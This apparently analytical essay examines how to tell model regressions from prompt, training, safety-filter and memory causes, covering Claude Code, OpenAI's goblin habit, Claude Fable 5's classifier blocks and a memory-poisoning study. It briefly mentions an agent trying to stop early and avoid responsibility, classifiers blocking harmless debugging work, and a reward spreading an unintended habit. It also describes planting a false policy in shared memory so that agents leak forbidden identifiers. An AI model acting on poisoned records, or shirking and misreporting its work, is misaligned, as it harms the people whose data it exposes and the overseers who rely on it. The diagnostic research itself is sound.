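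Removing one line at a time, like restoring one layer at a time, can miss an interaction. Anthropic says the length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing only one may change nothing. A 50-line prompt contains 1,225 pairs of lines, so engineers can usually test only the pairs they have reason to suspect.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after the removal, and got better results from a script that counteracted them. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failings at once, and InfoQ gives no measurements, so any part of the script could have caused the improvement.

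### A decline that began in February

The three changes cannot explain everything that users measured. The analysis by benvanik covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. In the week of 9 February, the agent read 5.2 files for every edit. That fell to 2.8 a week later and 2.5 in the week of 2 March. The estimated length of its reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month and about 600 in the second half of March, so most of that decline came before the first of Anthropic's three changes.

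The analysis attributed the decline to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from stored transcripts, but the hiding began only on 5 March. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. That date fits the timing of the decline much better, but the release of the new model fits it equally well.

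In a later comment about five transcripts from another user, bcherny wrote that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default for that user. On the turns where the model had invented facts, it had done no reasoning. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results. Adaptive thinking remains a possible fourth cause, since Anthropic's report of 23 April doesn't mention it.

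The user's work had also changed. benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March. A script that detected the agent trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik had written the script in response to such incidents, so the count of zero before that date is not a fair baseline.

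*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that many users suspected Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic told the magazine that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. A shortage could still have been a motive for lowering effort and shortening histories, since both save computing power. It would not have been the cause, because more servers would not have stopped Claude Code from deleting the reasoning.

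If Anthropic had instead been cutting the model's reasoning whenever its servers were busy, the model should have reasoned less at busy times. In benvanik's data, reasoning was about 10% longer outside working hours than during them before 8 March, but about 18% shorter after that date. The analysis still suggested rationing because reasoning was longest late at night, but the highest hourly figure came from only 13 blocks of reasoning.

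## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins: the prompt or the training

Engineers can test a line of a system prompt by deleting it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's length limit. A habit that comes from training is harder to trace because it is in the model's weights, and changing the prompt doesn't remove it. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, its own investigation of such a habit and the source of most of the evidence. Over several versions, its models had mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

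### Four explanations

OpenAI first counted how often ChatGPT used "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the words. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, and a rare word can nearly triple and still be rare. A rise is also less surprising because OpenAI checked these words after someone had already noticed them. The company was not alarmed. In March 2026, with GPT-5.4, the words became even more common, and Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation".

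OpenAI then found that the word was especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". OpenAI had also trained the model for this personality with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Later models may learn from such answers too, through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. That leaves four possible causes:

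| Cause | Where the words should appear | What should remove them |
|---|---|---|
| An internet trend | In all kinds of responses | Different training text |
| The Nerdy prompt | In responses written under that prompt | Removing the prompt |
| The reward for the Nerdy personality | Mostly under the prompt, possibly elsewhere, and more often as training goes on | Retraining without the reward |
| Model outputs reused as training data | In later models, with or without the prompt | Filtering the data |

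OpenAI had seen a reward cause a fixation before. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Paul Christiano's team there trained an early GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored well, so the model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

### 78 times the rate

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate relative to the average:

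- Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

The average Nerdy response therefore contained 26.7 / 0.342, or about 78, times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere.

OpenAI argued that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly, and a 78-fold gap is hard to explain that way. Differences in topic may explain part of the gap, since people who choose a nerdy personality may play more fantasy games, where goblins are an ordinary topic, but they could hardly explain all of it. Suppose goblins come up only in conversations about fantasy, and equally often in everyone's. Even if every Nerdy conversation were about fantasy, the gap would reach 78 only if fantasy made up no more than 1.3% of everyone else's conversations. An investigator could rule out differences in topic by sending the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt.

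The gap is also large enough to make comparisons between versions misleading. If Nerdy's share of responses grew from zero to 2.5% while the rate within each group stayed the same, overall mentions per response would rise by 193%. That is more than the 175% rise OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1, so a change in users' settings could in principle look like a change in the model. OpenAI does not break the 175% down by personality.

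The prompt and the training both predict that creature words would be concentrated under the Nerdy prompt, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. A prompt that asks for playful language could bring out creature words even if no reward had ever favoured them, because programmers have written about such creatures for decades. For example, a commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the day before users there learned of OpenAI's explanation, quotes an old Unix manual in which a gnome gathers the characters that the user types. A reward that applied only under the Nerdy prompt would also teach the model to use the words mainly under that prompt.

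### What happened during training

To tell whether the prompt or the training caused the goblin mentions, an investigator has to hold the prompt fixed and see whether training changes how often they appear. OpenAI started with the rewards, using its programming agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

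If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, responses that mentioned them would still score higher in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with higher scores in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and a similar share of a larger number would be even less likely.

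The percentage does not show how much higher the scores were, or whether the word itself raised them. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful in general, and the reward was meant for playfulness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again. The habit could grow in either case, because reinforcement makes a high-scoring answer more likely as a whole, including words that added nothing to the score. Mother Jones attributes the scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI does not say whether people or a model produced them.

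OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. This is the strongest evidence that the prompt was not the only cause, since it could not have caused the rise in samples that didn't include it. An internet trend is also an unlikely cause, because it would have had to enter the training data during the run.

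Equal proportions also mean that this training did not create the 78-fold gap. Suppose training triples the rate with the prompt, from 1% to 3%. The rate without the prompt also triples, from about 0.013% to 0.038%, so it is still 78 times lower. If the proportions in live traffic were similar, the gap must come from the prompt's own effect or from earlier training, while the later training explains why goblins became more common everywhere.

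A habit can spread in this way, but doesn't always. After OpenAI's account appeared, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested them under the others. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts appeared mostly under those prompts. Across goblins and three other behaviours, a habit tended to spread less the further the training prompt moved the model's internal activations from their state without a system prompt (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). Because the researchers had the models imitate examples instead of rewarding them, the experiment is analogous to OpenAI's case but does not test it.

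Developers cannot yet predict such side effects well. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that bringing out one trait in a model also changes traits that nobody targeted, and that none of the methods tested predicted these changes with high accuracy.

### Outputs that become training data

OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model starts to mention them more often. Some of its answers are then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model use the word even more often.

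Suppose, with invented figures, that the reward doubles the rate of goblin mentions each time OpenAI trains a new model. If every model starts from clean data at 0.1%, each ends at 0.2%. If each model instead starts at the previous model's final rate, the first three end at 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. Removing the reward after the third model stops the growth, but the fourth still starts at 0.8% unless someone also filters the data.

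OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so counting every creature name would overstate the problem. The search shows that the model could have learned the habit from this data, but how much the data contributed is unknown. To find out, OpenAI would have to train one copy of a model on the full data and another on the same data without the creature examples.

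### Retiring Nerdy, and the model that never had it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, in effect running a prompt ablation on live traffic, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions should have fallen by about 66%. We would expect the same fall whether the model's response to the prompt came from a reward or from old programming manuals. The drop therefore suggests that the prompt brought out the habit in GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show where the habit came from.

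GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4. Neither the Nerdy prompt nor growth in Nerdy users can explain that increase. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so both the reward and the reused outputs could have affected it. The comparison does not show which mattered more.

Once the story spread, users began trying to provoke "goblin mode", which may have inflated later counts. But OpenAI's employees had noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, which runs a service for comparing models, as saying it also saw the increase in its own traffic, where it gave the models no instruction about gremlins.

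The same post shows how a small test can mislead. Its writer asked five GPT models short questions, ten times each. Asked to name a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also never mentioned goblins in ten answers about what it would discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. The writer took the results as evidence against a training artefact and leaned towards a weak effect of coding personas. But with no mentions in ten answers, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The questions were also poorly suited to detecting the habit, which was to use goblins as metaphors while explaining something else.

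### Retraining without the reward

OpenAI measured the concentration, the reward's preference and the parallel rise during training. It inferred from these measurements that the Nerdy reward caused the wider habit, and writes that the evidence "suggests" this. Developers often train a model with several rewards at once. If another reward also favoured whimsical language, it could have raised mentions in the samples without the Nerdy prompt.

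OpenAI could test this by retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, starting from the same saved weights and keeping every other reward and all the tasks, including those with the Nerdy prompt. Suppose goblin mentions without the prompt rose from 0.02% to 0.10% in the original run, but only to 0.04% in the new one. The Nerdy reward would then account for three quarters of the original increase. If mentions rose to 0.10% again, the reward would not be the cause of that increase, even if it favoured goblins. Training runs vary by chance, so each version would need several runs, which is expensive for a large model.

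OpenAI reports no such experiment. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which was a reasonable way to fix the problem. But if a later model doesn't keep mentioning goblins, we won't know which change was responsible.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on models with between one and two billion parameters. One model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The lists could not include the animals' names. Training still shifted the preferences of the model that wrote the lists slightly towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. In two set-ups, the researchers then removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourite animals. The shift disappeared, although training still changed the model about as much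 as before.

The result also suggests that, in OpenAI's repair, filtering the word out of the data might not be enough if the faulty reward stayed in place, because scores can pass on a preference without the word ever appearing. However, Kim and Choi found only small shifts, and did not detect any when the judge came from a different family of models.

### The instruction in Codex

GPT-5.5's training had begun too early to include the repair, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo notes that the instruction appeared twice.

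An instruction not to mention goblins can suppress the habit without removing its cause. The probability of the next word depends on both the model's weights and its input, so the instruction can make "goblin" very unlikely without changing the weights. The habit can then return wherever the instruction is missing. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines that mention goblins, so any user can compare its behaviour with and without them.

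Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between suppressing a behaviour and removing it. They trained a small model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt with an instruction to refuse them lowered the rate to 26.2%. With the same prompt, the original model accepted none. The instruction therefore suppressed about three quarters of the change that training had caused.

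An investigator who saw goblins disappear from Codex after OpenAI added a prompt instruction against mentioning them might wrongly conclude that the old prompt had caused them. If OpenAI keeps that instruction for the next model, a low count of creature words in Codex won't show whether the new training worked. To find out, the company has to count them with the instruction removed.

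## Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026: a weaker model or a stricter filter

A safety filter can hide an ability that a model still has, just as the instruction in Codex could hide a habit that was still in the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later, when the US government applied export controls to it. The model returned on 1 July, and some users claimed that it had become less able. Its debugging score on the coding benchmark BridgeBench had reportedly fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. But it reportedly did about as well as before in Arena's blind votes, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

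Anthropic had changed at least the model's safeguards in the meantime. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past them, and that Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that acts as a safety filter, to block that method. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The statement mentions no change to the model itself, but doesn't explicitly rule one out.

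### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic said in June that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

What the user gets after a block depends on the product and its settings:

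| Product and setting | After a block | Usual effect on a test score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, by default | Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers | The score mixes two models |
| The same apps with automatic switching off | The conversation pauses | The task stays unfinished |
| API by default | The program receives a refusal | The task counts as a failure |
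| API with fallback configured | Opus 4.8 answers | The score mixes two models |

A single block can also affect later answers. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. On the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", which can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so a new file in an agent's workspace could trigger a block and make the agent seem less capable, even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

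### One score from two models

If the fallback model answers a share f of the tasks, the score is a weighted average:

observed score = (1 − f) × model score + f × fallback score

Suppose the filter blocks half the tasks and Opus 4.8 answers those as the fallback. If Fable 5 scores 70 on the tasks it answers and Opus 4.8 scores 60 on the blocked ones, the observed score is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65. With fallback switched off and blocked tasks counted as failures, the score is 35. A tester could therefore see a 30-point drop even though the model and the filter haven't changed.

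The formula doesn't give Fable 5's score without the filter. The classifiers select tasks by subject, and those tasks may be easier or harder than the rest. For example, a security flaw may be of a well-known type that a strong model finds at once, or finding it may require understanding a whole program. If Fable 5 would have scored 90 on the blocked half, its overall score without the filter would be 80, so the filter lowers the score by 15 points even with fallback. If it would have scored 65 on that half, the overall score would be 67.5, and the filter lowers it by only 2.5 points. Leaving out the blocked tasks gives 70 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

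The formula is also only approximate for agents, because they may switch models partway through a task. If a block interrupts an answer the user has already started to receive, Opus 4.8 may have to continue from the visible text without Fable 5's reasoning.

### How evaluators scored refusals in June

These choices affected Fable 5's scores even before the suspension. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, let Opus 4.8 answer blocked requests. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.8 solved 60% of the blocked tasks, counting them all as failures would have lowered Fable 5's score by roughly 5 points and eliminated its lead. This estimate is rough because the index combines ten different tests.

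*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published scores under both rules. The choice of rule barely changed Fable 5's score on the company's overall index, which was 75.14% when Opus 4.8's answers counted and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

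If both GPQA scores come from the same set of answers, we can also use them to estimate how many questions the filter blocked. Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of all the questions, so the filter blocked at least that many. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so the filter blocked at most 44.4%. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it was allowed to answer, and its 94th place is almost useless as a measure of its scientific knowledge.

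Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports a pass rate of 22.8% for runs that Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% for runs that switched to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. It also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. These figures don't fit together. If 35% of runs had switched, the overall rate would be 21.0%, whereas a rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% switched. The two counts may define an affected task differently, and anyone using the formula needs to know which definition applies.

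A chart in the same article puts the fallback rate on ProgramBench at 100%. If Opus 4.8 took over at the start of every task, a ProgramBench score published under Fable 5's name would measure only Opus 4.8.

### The scores after 1 July

The reported fall in the BridgeBench score, from 86.2% in June to 25.9% in July, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If the scores are success rates, the difference has a z-score of nearly 5 even with only 20 tasks in each test. A filter could produce such a fall if blocked tasks counted as failures. It would have had to block about 70% of the tasks in July, assuming that it blocked none in June and that the blocked tasks were as difficult as the others.

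As with the misrouted requests in 2025, a rare block can affect most of an agent's tasks. If each request has a 2% chance of being blocked, a task with 60 independent requests has a 70% chance of at least one block. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that a refusal typically scores zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An agent that works well for an hour can therefore score zero because of one block near the end.

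Fallback to Opus 4.8 would explain the result less easily. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered everything, the score would have fallen only to Opus 4.8's own level. An investigator should run Opus 4.8 alone on the same tasks. If it scores well above 25.9, fallback alone cannot explain the drop. The investigator should also confirm that both tests used the same tasks, harness and platform. For example, UK AISI's software ignores the fallback setting on Amazon Bedrock, so a test moved there could produce refusals where Opus 4.8 would otherwise have answered. Until the investigator knows these details, the score of 25.9 is not evidence that the model became weaker.

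Arena's result is evidence against a large general decline, but it could easily miss a problem with debugging. Suppose Fable 5 wins 60% of its votes, Opus 4.8 would win 52% in its place, and 5% of prompts fall back to Opus 4.8. The win rate would then drop to 59.6%. Arena would need about 236,000 votes before the change and another 236,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes linking every prompt, model version and vote in its coding comparisons to a traceable ID. If the records show which model answered, Arena could compare votes on Fable 5's own answers before and after the suspension.

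Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, published more detailed results. They come from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*:

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, software engineering | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| – Integration (building and connecting systems) | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| – Observability (diagnosing and debugging) | 69.7% | 50.3% |
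| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The June score for APEX-SWE has a margin of error of 6.2 points. If that is a 95% margin and the later score has a similar one, the drop is probably real (z-score of about 2.4). Almost all of the drop came from debugging, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests. A generally weaker model should also have done worse on APEX-Agents.

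Mercor blames the classifier, but gives no fallback rate. Opus 4.8 had scored about 44% on Observability in June. If the blocked tasks were typical of the rest and Opus 4.8 answered them, the filter would have had to block about 74% of all tasks to bring Fable 5's score down to 50.3%. If blocked tasks counted as failures instead, 28% would be enough. Both figures assume that the filter blocked none of these tasks in June. Mercor could test its explanation by publishing the share of tasks blocked and the scores on the rest. If Fable 5 scored about 70% on those unblocked tasks in both June and the later run, the filter would account for the drop.

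*Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports another July result, in which Fable 5 solved 29.1% of tasks to the benchmark's standards of design, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that users were not simply getting Opus 4.8 under another name, but without a June score, we can't tell from this result whether Fable 5 had changed.

A stricter filter best explains these results together. It would reduce debugging performance and change little else, and Anthropic announced this side effect before anyone had tested the returned model. Accidental misrouting, as in 2025, would be unlikely to affect mainly debugging. The remaining alternative is that the model itself changed in a way that damaged its debugging and little else, and nothing published so far rules that out.

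### Cannot, will not, blocked or replaced

A failed task may mean that the model lacked the ability, declined to help, never got the chance, or handed over to another model. The API's records distinguish most of these cases:

| What happened | Signs in the record | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the task | A normal ending, with Fable 5 named as the model that answered | It also fails harmless tasks of the same kind and difficulty |
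| The model will not do it | A refusal without a classifier's category, or a reply that declines in ordinary words | It succeeds at a harmless task that needs the same skill |
| A classifier blocked it | The stop reason "refusal", often with a category such as "cyber" | The same model succeeds under authorised access without that classifier |
| Another model answered | Opus 4.8 named as the model that answered, and a fallback entry in the record of attempts | Opus 4.8 alone gets a similar score on the same tasks |

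The stop reason field records why a response ended. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) adds that the model's own refusals have the same stop reason as classifier blocks. The refusal's category normally shows which classifier intervened, but it can be empty, and then the record alone may not show whether the model or a classifier refused.

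Bricken and colleagues recommend using the usage.iterations field, which records attempts, to detect a fallback. A marker in the response also shows where one model took over from the other, but it is absent when sticky routing sends a request directly to Opus 4.8. Investigators need to check each agent's record separately, because a block on one subagent moves only that subagent to Opus 4.8.

These signs help only if the developer makes its restrictions visible. In June, Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models visible to users and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026). Someone whose work had triggered the earlier, hidden restriction might have found no sign of it in the logs, but tests that compare results would still have been useful.

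One such test uses harmless matched tasks. An investigator could plant the same date-handling bug in a recipe app and in a login system, then ask the model to fix both. A model that has become worse at debugging should fail on both. If it fails only on the login system, the investigator should check the record for blocked requests. The login system may also be harder to understand, so the test needs many pairs and a check that another model does equally well on both versions.

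Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 provides a more direct test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5, which only approved customers can use, has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but none of these classifiers. A customer with access to both could have run the same debugging tasks on each model in June and July. If Fable 5 fell from 70% to 50% while Mythos 5 stayed at 70%, the filter would be the likely cause. If both fell to 50%, the cause would more likely be the shared model or the test. The customer would have to check which safeguards applied to its own access, because Anthropic's launch announcement says only that they are lifted for Mythos 5 "in some areas".

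Other customers may be able to make a similar comparison with later models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes programmes that give verified security and life sciences organisations broader access. An organisation that joins one could compare results from before and after it gets that access, as long as the model version stays the same.

The date of each test matters too, because Anthropic kept adjusting the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a revision meant to block fewer harmless biology requests. The revision reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on 6 August and other cloud platforms later. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score on a biology test could therefore rise without any change to Fable 5, because f is smaller or because the fallback model is better.

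The September release of Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Anthropic both upgraded the model and adjusted its safety interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task worded like the report of a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. Only the stop reasons from the failed attempts could show whether Fable 5 had been unable to make the repairs or a classifier had stopped it.

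### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had used a similar arrangement in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with advanced cybersecurity skills. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which had weaker cybersecurity skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the monitors could also flag legitimate security work and work unrelated to security.

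At first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program showed a notice when OpenAI rerouted a user's request. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. API request logs also showed which model had answered, but a programmer who used the ordinary version and never saw those logs could easily have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex had got worse.

Matched tasks would have been less useful here than with Fable 5, because OpenAI mostly checked accounts rather than individual requests. If the monitors flagged an account, GPT-5.2 might answer even that account's harmless requests, and the product would seem weaker at everything, as it would if OpenAI had replaced the model. The programmer could instead have compared results on a harmless task before and after joining Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for restoring access to users who verified their identity.

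OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but did not say how many users that included. As with the sticky routing of 2025, a small share of total traffic could still include nearly all the traffic from a few customers.

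## Stored memory mistaken for a flaw in the model

An agent that keeps breaking a rule may have a flawed model, or it may be following a document in its memory. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues argue in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) that companies will retrain the model in either case, and that the fault will return if a document caused it. Unlike the reasoning that Claude Code deleted within a session, such a document stays in memory and can affect every later session.

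### A false policy in shared memory

The researchers built a chain of three agents that writes reports for a company's board. One agent looks up the company's policies, the next summarises what they require, and the last writes the report. LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents, runs the chain. All three agents share a ChromaDB database, which returns the three stored documents closest in meaning to each query. After every session, the harness saves the agents' outputs to the database.

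The database contained 90 genuine documents. The researchers added a single false policy, which led the agents to include forbidden customer or patient identifiers in their reports. They tried 70 such policies, 50 for finance and 20 for health care, and ran the agents with and without each one. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 65 of the 70 policies increased violations. Across those 65, the share of the agents' outputs with a forbidden identifier rose by an average of 69 percentage points.

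Only the false policy differed between the two conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that the policy caused the extra violations. It is less certain how common the violations were. A text search found an identifier in 19.5% of outputs, while a check that included another language model as judge flagged 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without naming it, but an overly strict judge would also produce a gap.

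The team then took 64 confirmed violations and applied three published methods that name a cause from the log alone:

| How the method reads the log | Verdicts on the 64 violations |
|---|---|
| All at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" |
| By binary search | 64 "model" |
| Step by step | 64 "memory, ambiguous" |

The paper's abstract claims that the attribution system identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did so. The ambiguous verdicts could have prompted someone to check the memory, although the paper assumes that a company would retrain anyway.

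The right answer was "memory" every time, just as every number in the list given to GPT-4 was prime. To test whether a method can tell the two causes apart, the researchers would also have needed violations by a badly trained model with clean memory.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish the two causes, but the proof assumes that nothing in the log reveals the false policy. In 59 of the 65 effective cases, the agent's reasoning cited that policy as its authority. An investigator could have identified the policy as false by comparing it with the company's official list.

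The cycle of retraining and relapse is hypothetical, since the team did not retrain any model. The paper says that field data show 31 organisations in this cycle, but its introduction describes them as companies deliberately altering the memory of AI assistants.

### From a stored record to an answer

The scenario is still plausible, because retraining leaves the store untouched. A record passes through four stages before it affects an answer:

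| Stage | Evidence it leaves | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: the system stores a fact, summary or document | The record, with its date and source if the system keeps them | The system overwrites a correct preference with a wrong one |
| Retrieval: a search selects records for the current task | The query, and the records returned in order | An outdated record ranks above the current one |
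| Insertion: the harness adds them to the prompt | The full text of the model's input | The harness leaves out where the record came from |
| Use: the model answers | The answer, reasoning and tool calls | The model has the right fact but does not apply it |

Retraining changes how the model uses a record, but the harness keeps inserting that record into the prompt. Training might teach the model to leave out identifiers regardless of what a policy says, which would suppress the violation much as the instruction in Codex suppressed goblins. The next model would still receive the record, and the retrained model might have learned to disregard genuine policies too.

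Records can go wrong without an attacker. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists a bug in which all customers using an agent at the same time shared one memory store. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that failed to store memories because a name was too long. A true record can also mislead if it comes from a task with different goals. *SHIELDA* (2025) distinguishes such records from outdated ones.

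The faulty stage is often hard to find, because the system may have written the record long before the failure. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *MemTrace* that an ordinary log lists events in order without showing which earlier message produced a given record. They recorded these links for four memory systems and had people diagnose 160 failures. The best automatic method identified the faulty operation in 46% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that read the whole log at once.

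Retrieval is a sensible stage to check first. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of retrieving them. Average accuracy on a test of long conversations ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the retrieval method, but varied by only 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the writing method.

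An investigator can distinguish a failure to retrieve a memory from a failure to use it by giving the agent the right record directly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a record of a user's pollen allergy but recommends a picnic in a field. If the agent stops recommending the picnic once it receives the original conversation about the allergy, retrieval had failed. If it stops only when told "the user is allergic to pollen", it had failed to understand the conversation. If it still recommends the picnic after being told this, it is failing to apply that fact.

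### Four tests of memory

Four experiments can show whether a fault depends on stored memory:

| Test | If the fault disappears | If the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run with empty memory | Something in memory was necessary | The fault does not need stored memory |
| Restore an earlier snapshot | A change to memory since then was necessary | The cause is older, or outside memory |
| Remove one record | That record was necessary | The record made no difference, or another record has the same effect |
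| Give the same memory to another model | The first model was necessary too | The memory can produce the fault in more than one model |

These readings hold only if nothing else changes, so the investigator should stop the agent from writing new memories during the test.

Emptying the memory removes useful facts along with bad ones. Suppose a bad record lowers the refund agent's success rate by 20 points while useful records raise it by 15. Emptying the memory would then raise the rate only from 70% to 75%, and the investigator may conclude that memory hardly matters. It also shortens the prompt, which can change a model's behaviour. Replacing the records with irrelevant text of the same length keeps the prompt length constant but still removes the useful facts.

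During a conversation, the error may remain in the dialogue as well as in memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted a false statement in a chatbot's answer and let the memory system store it. They later repaired the memory, the dialogue or both, then asked about the fact directly. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining errors, repairing the dialogue 27.5%, and repairing both 98.3%. The error could also disappear from ordinary answers while it was still in memory, so a few answers without the error do not show that it is gone from memory.

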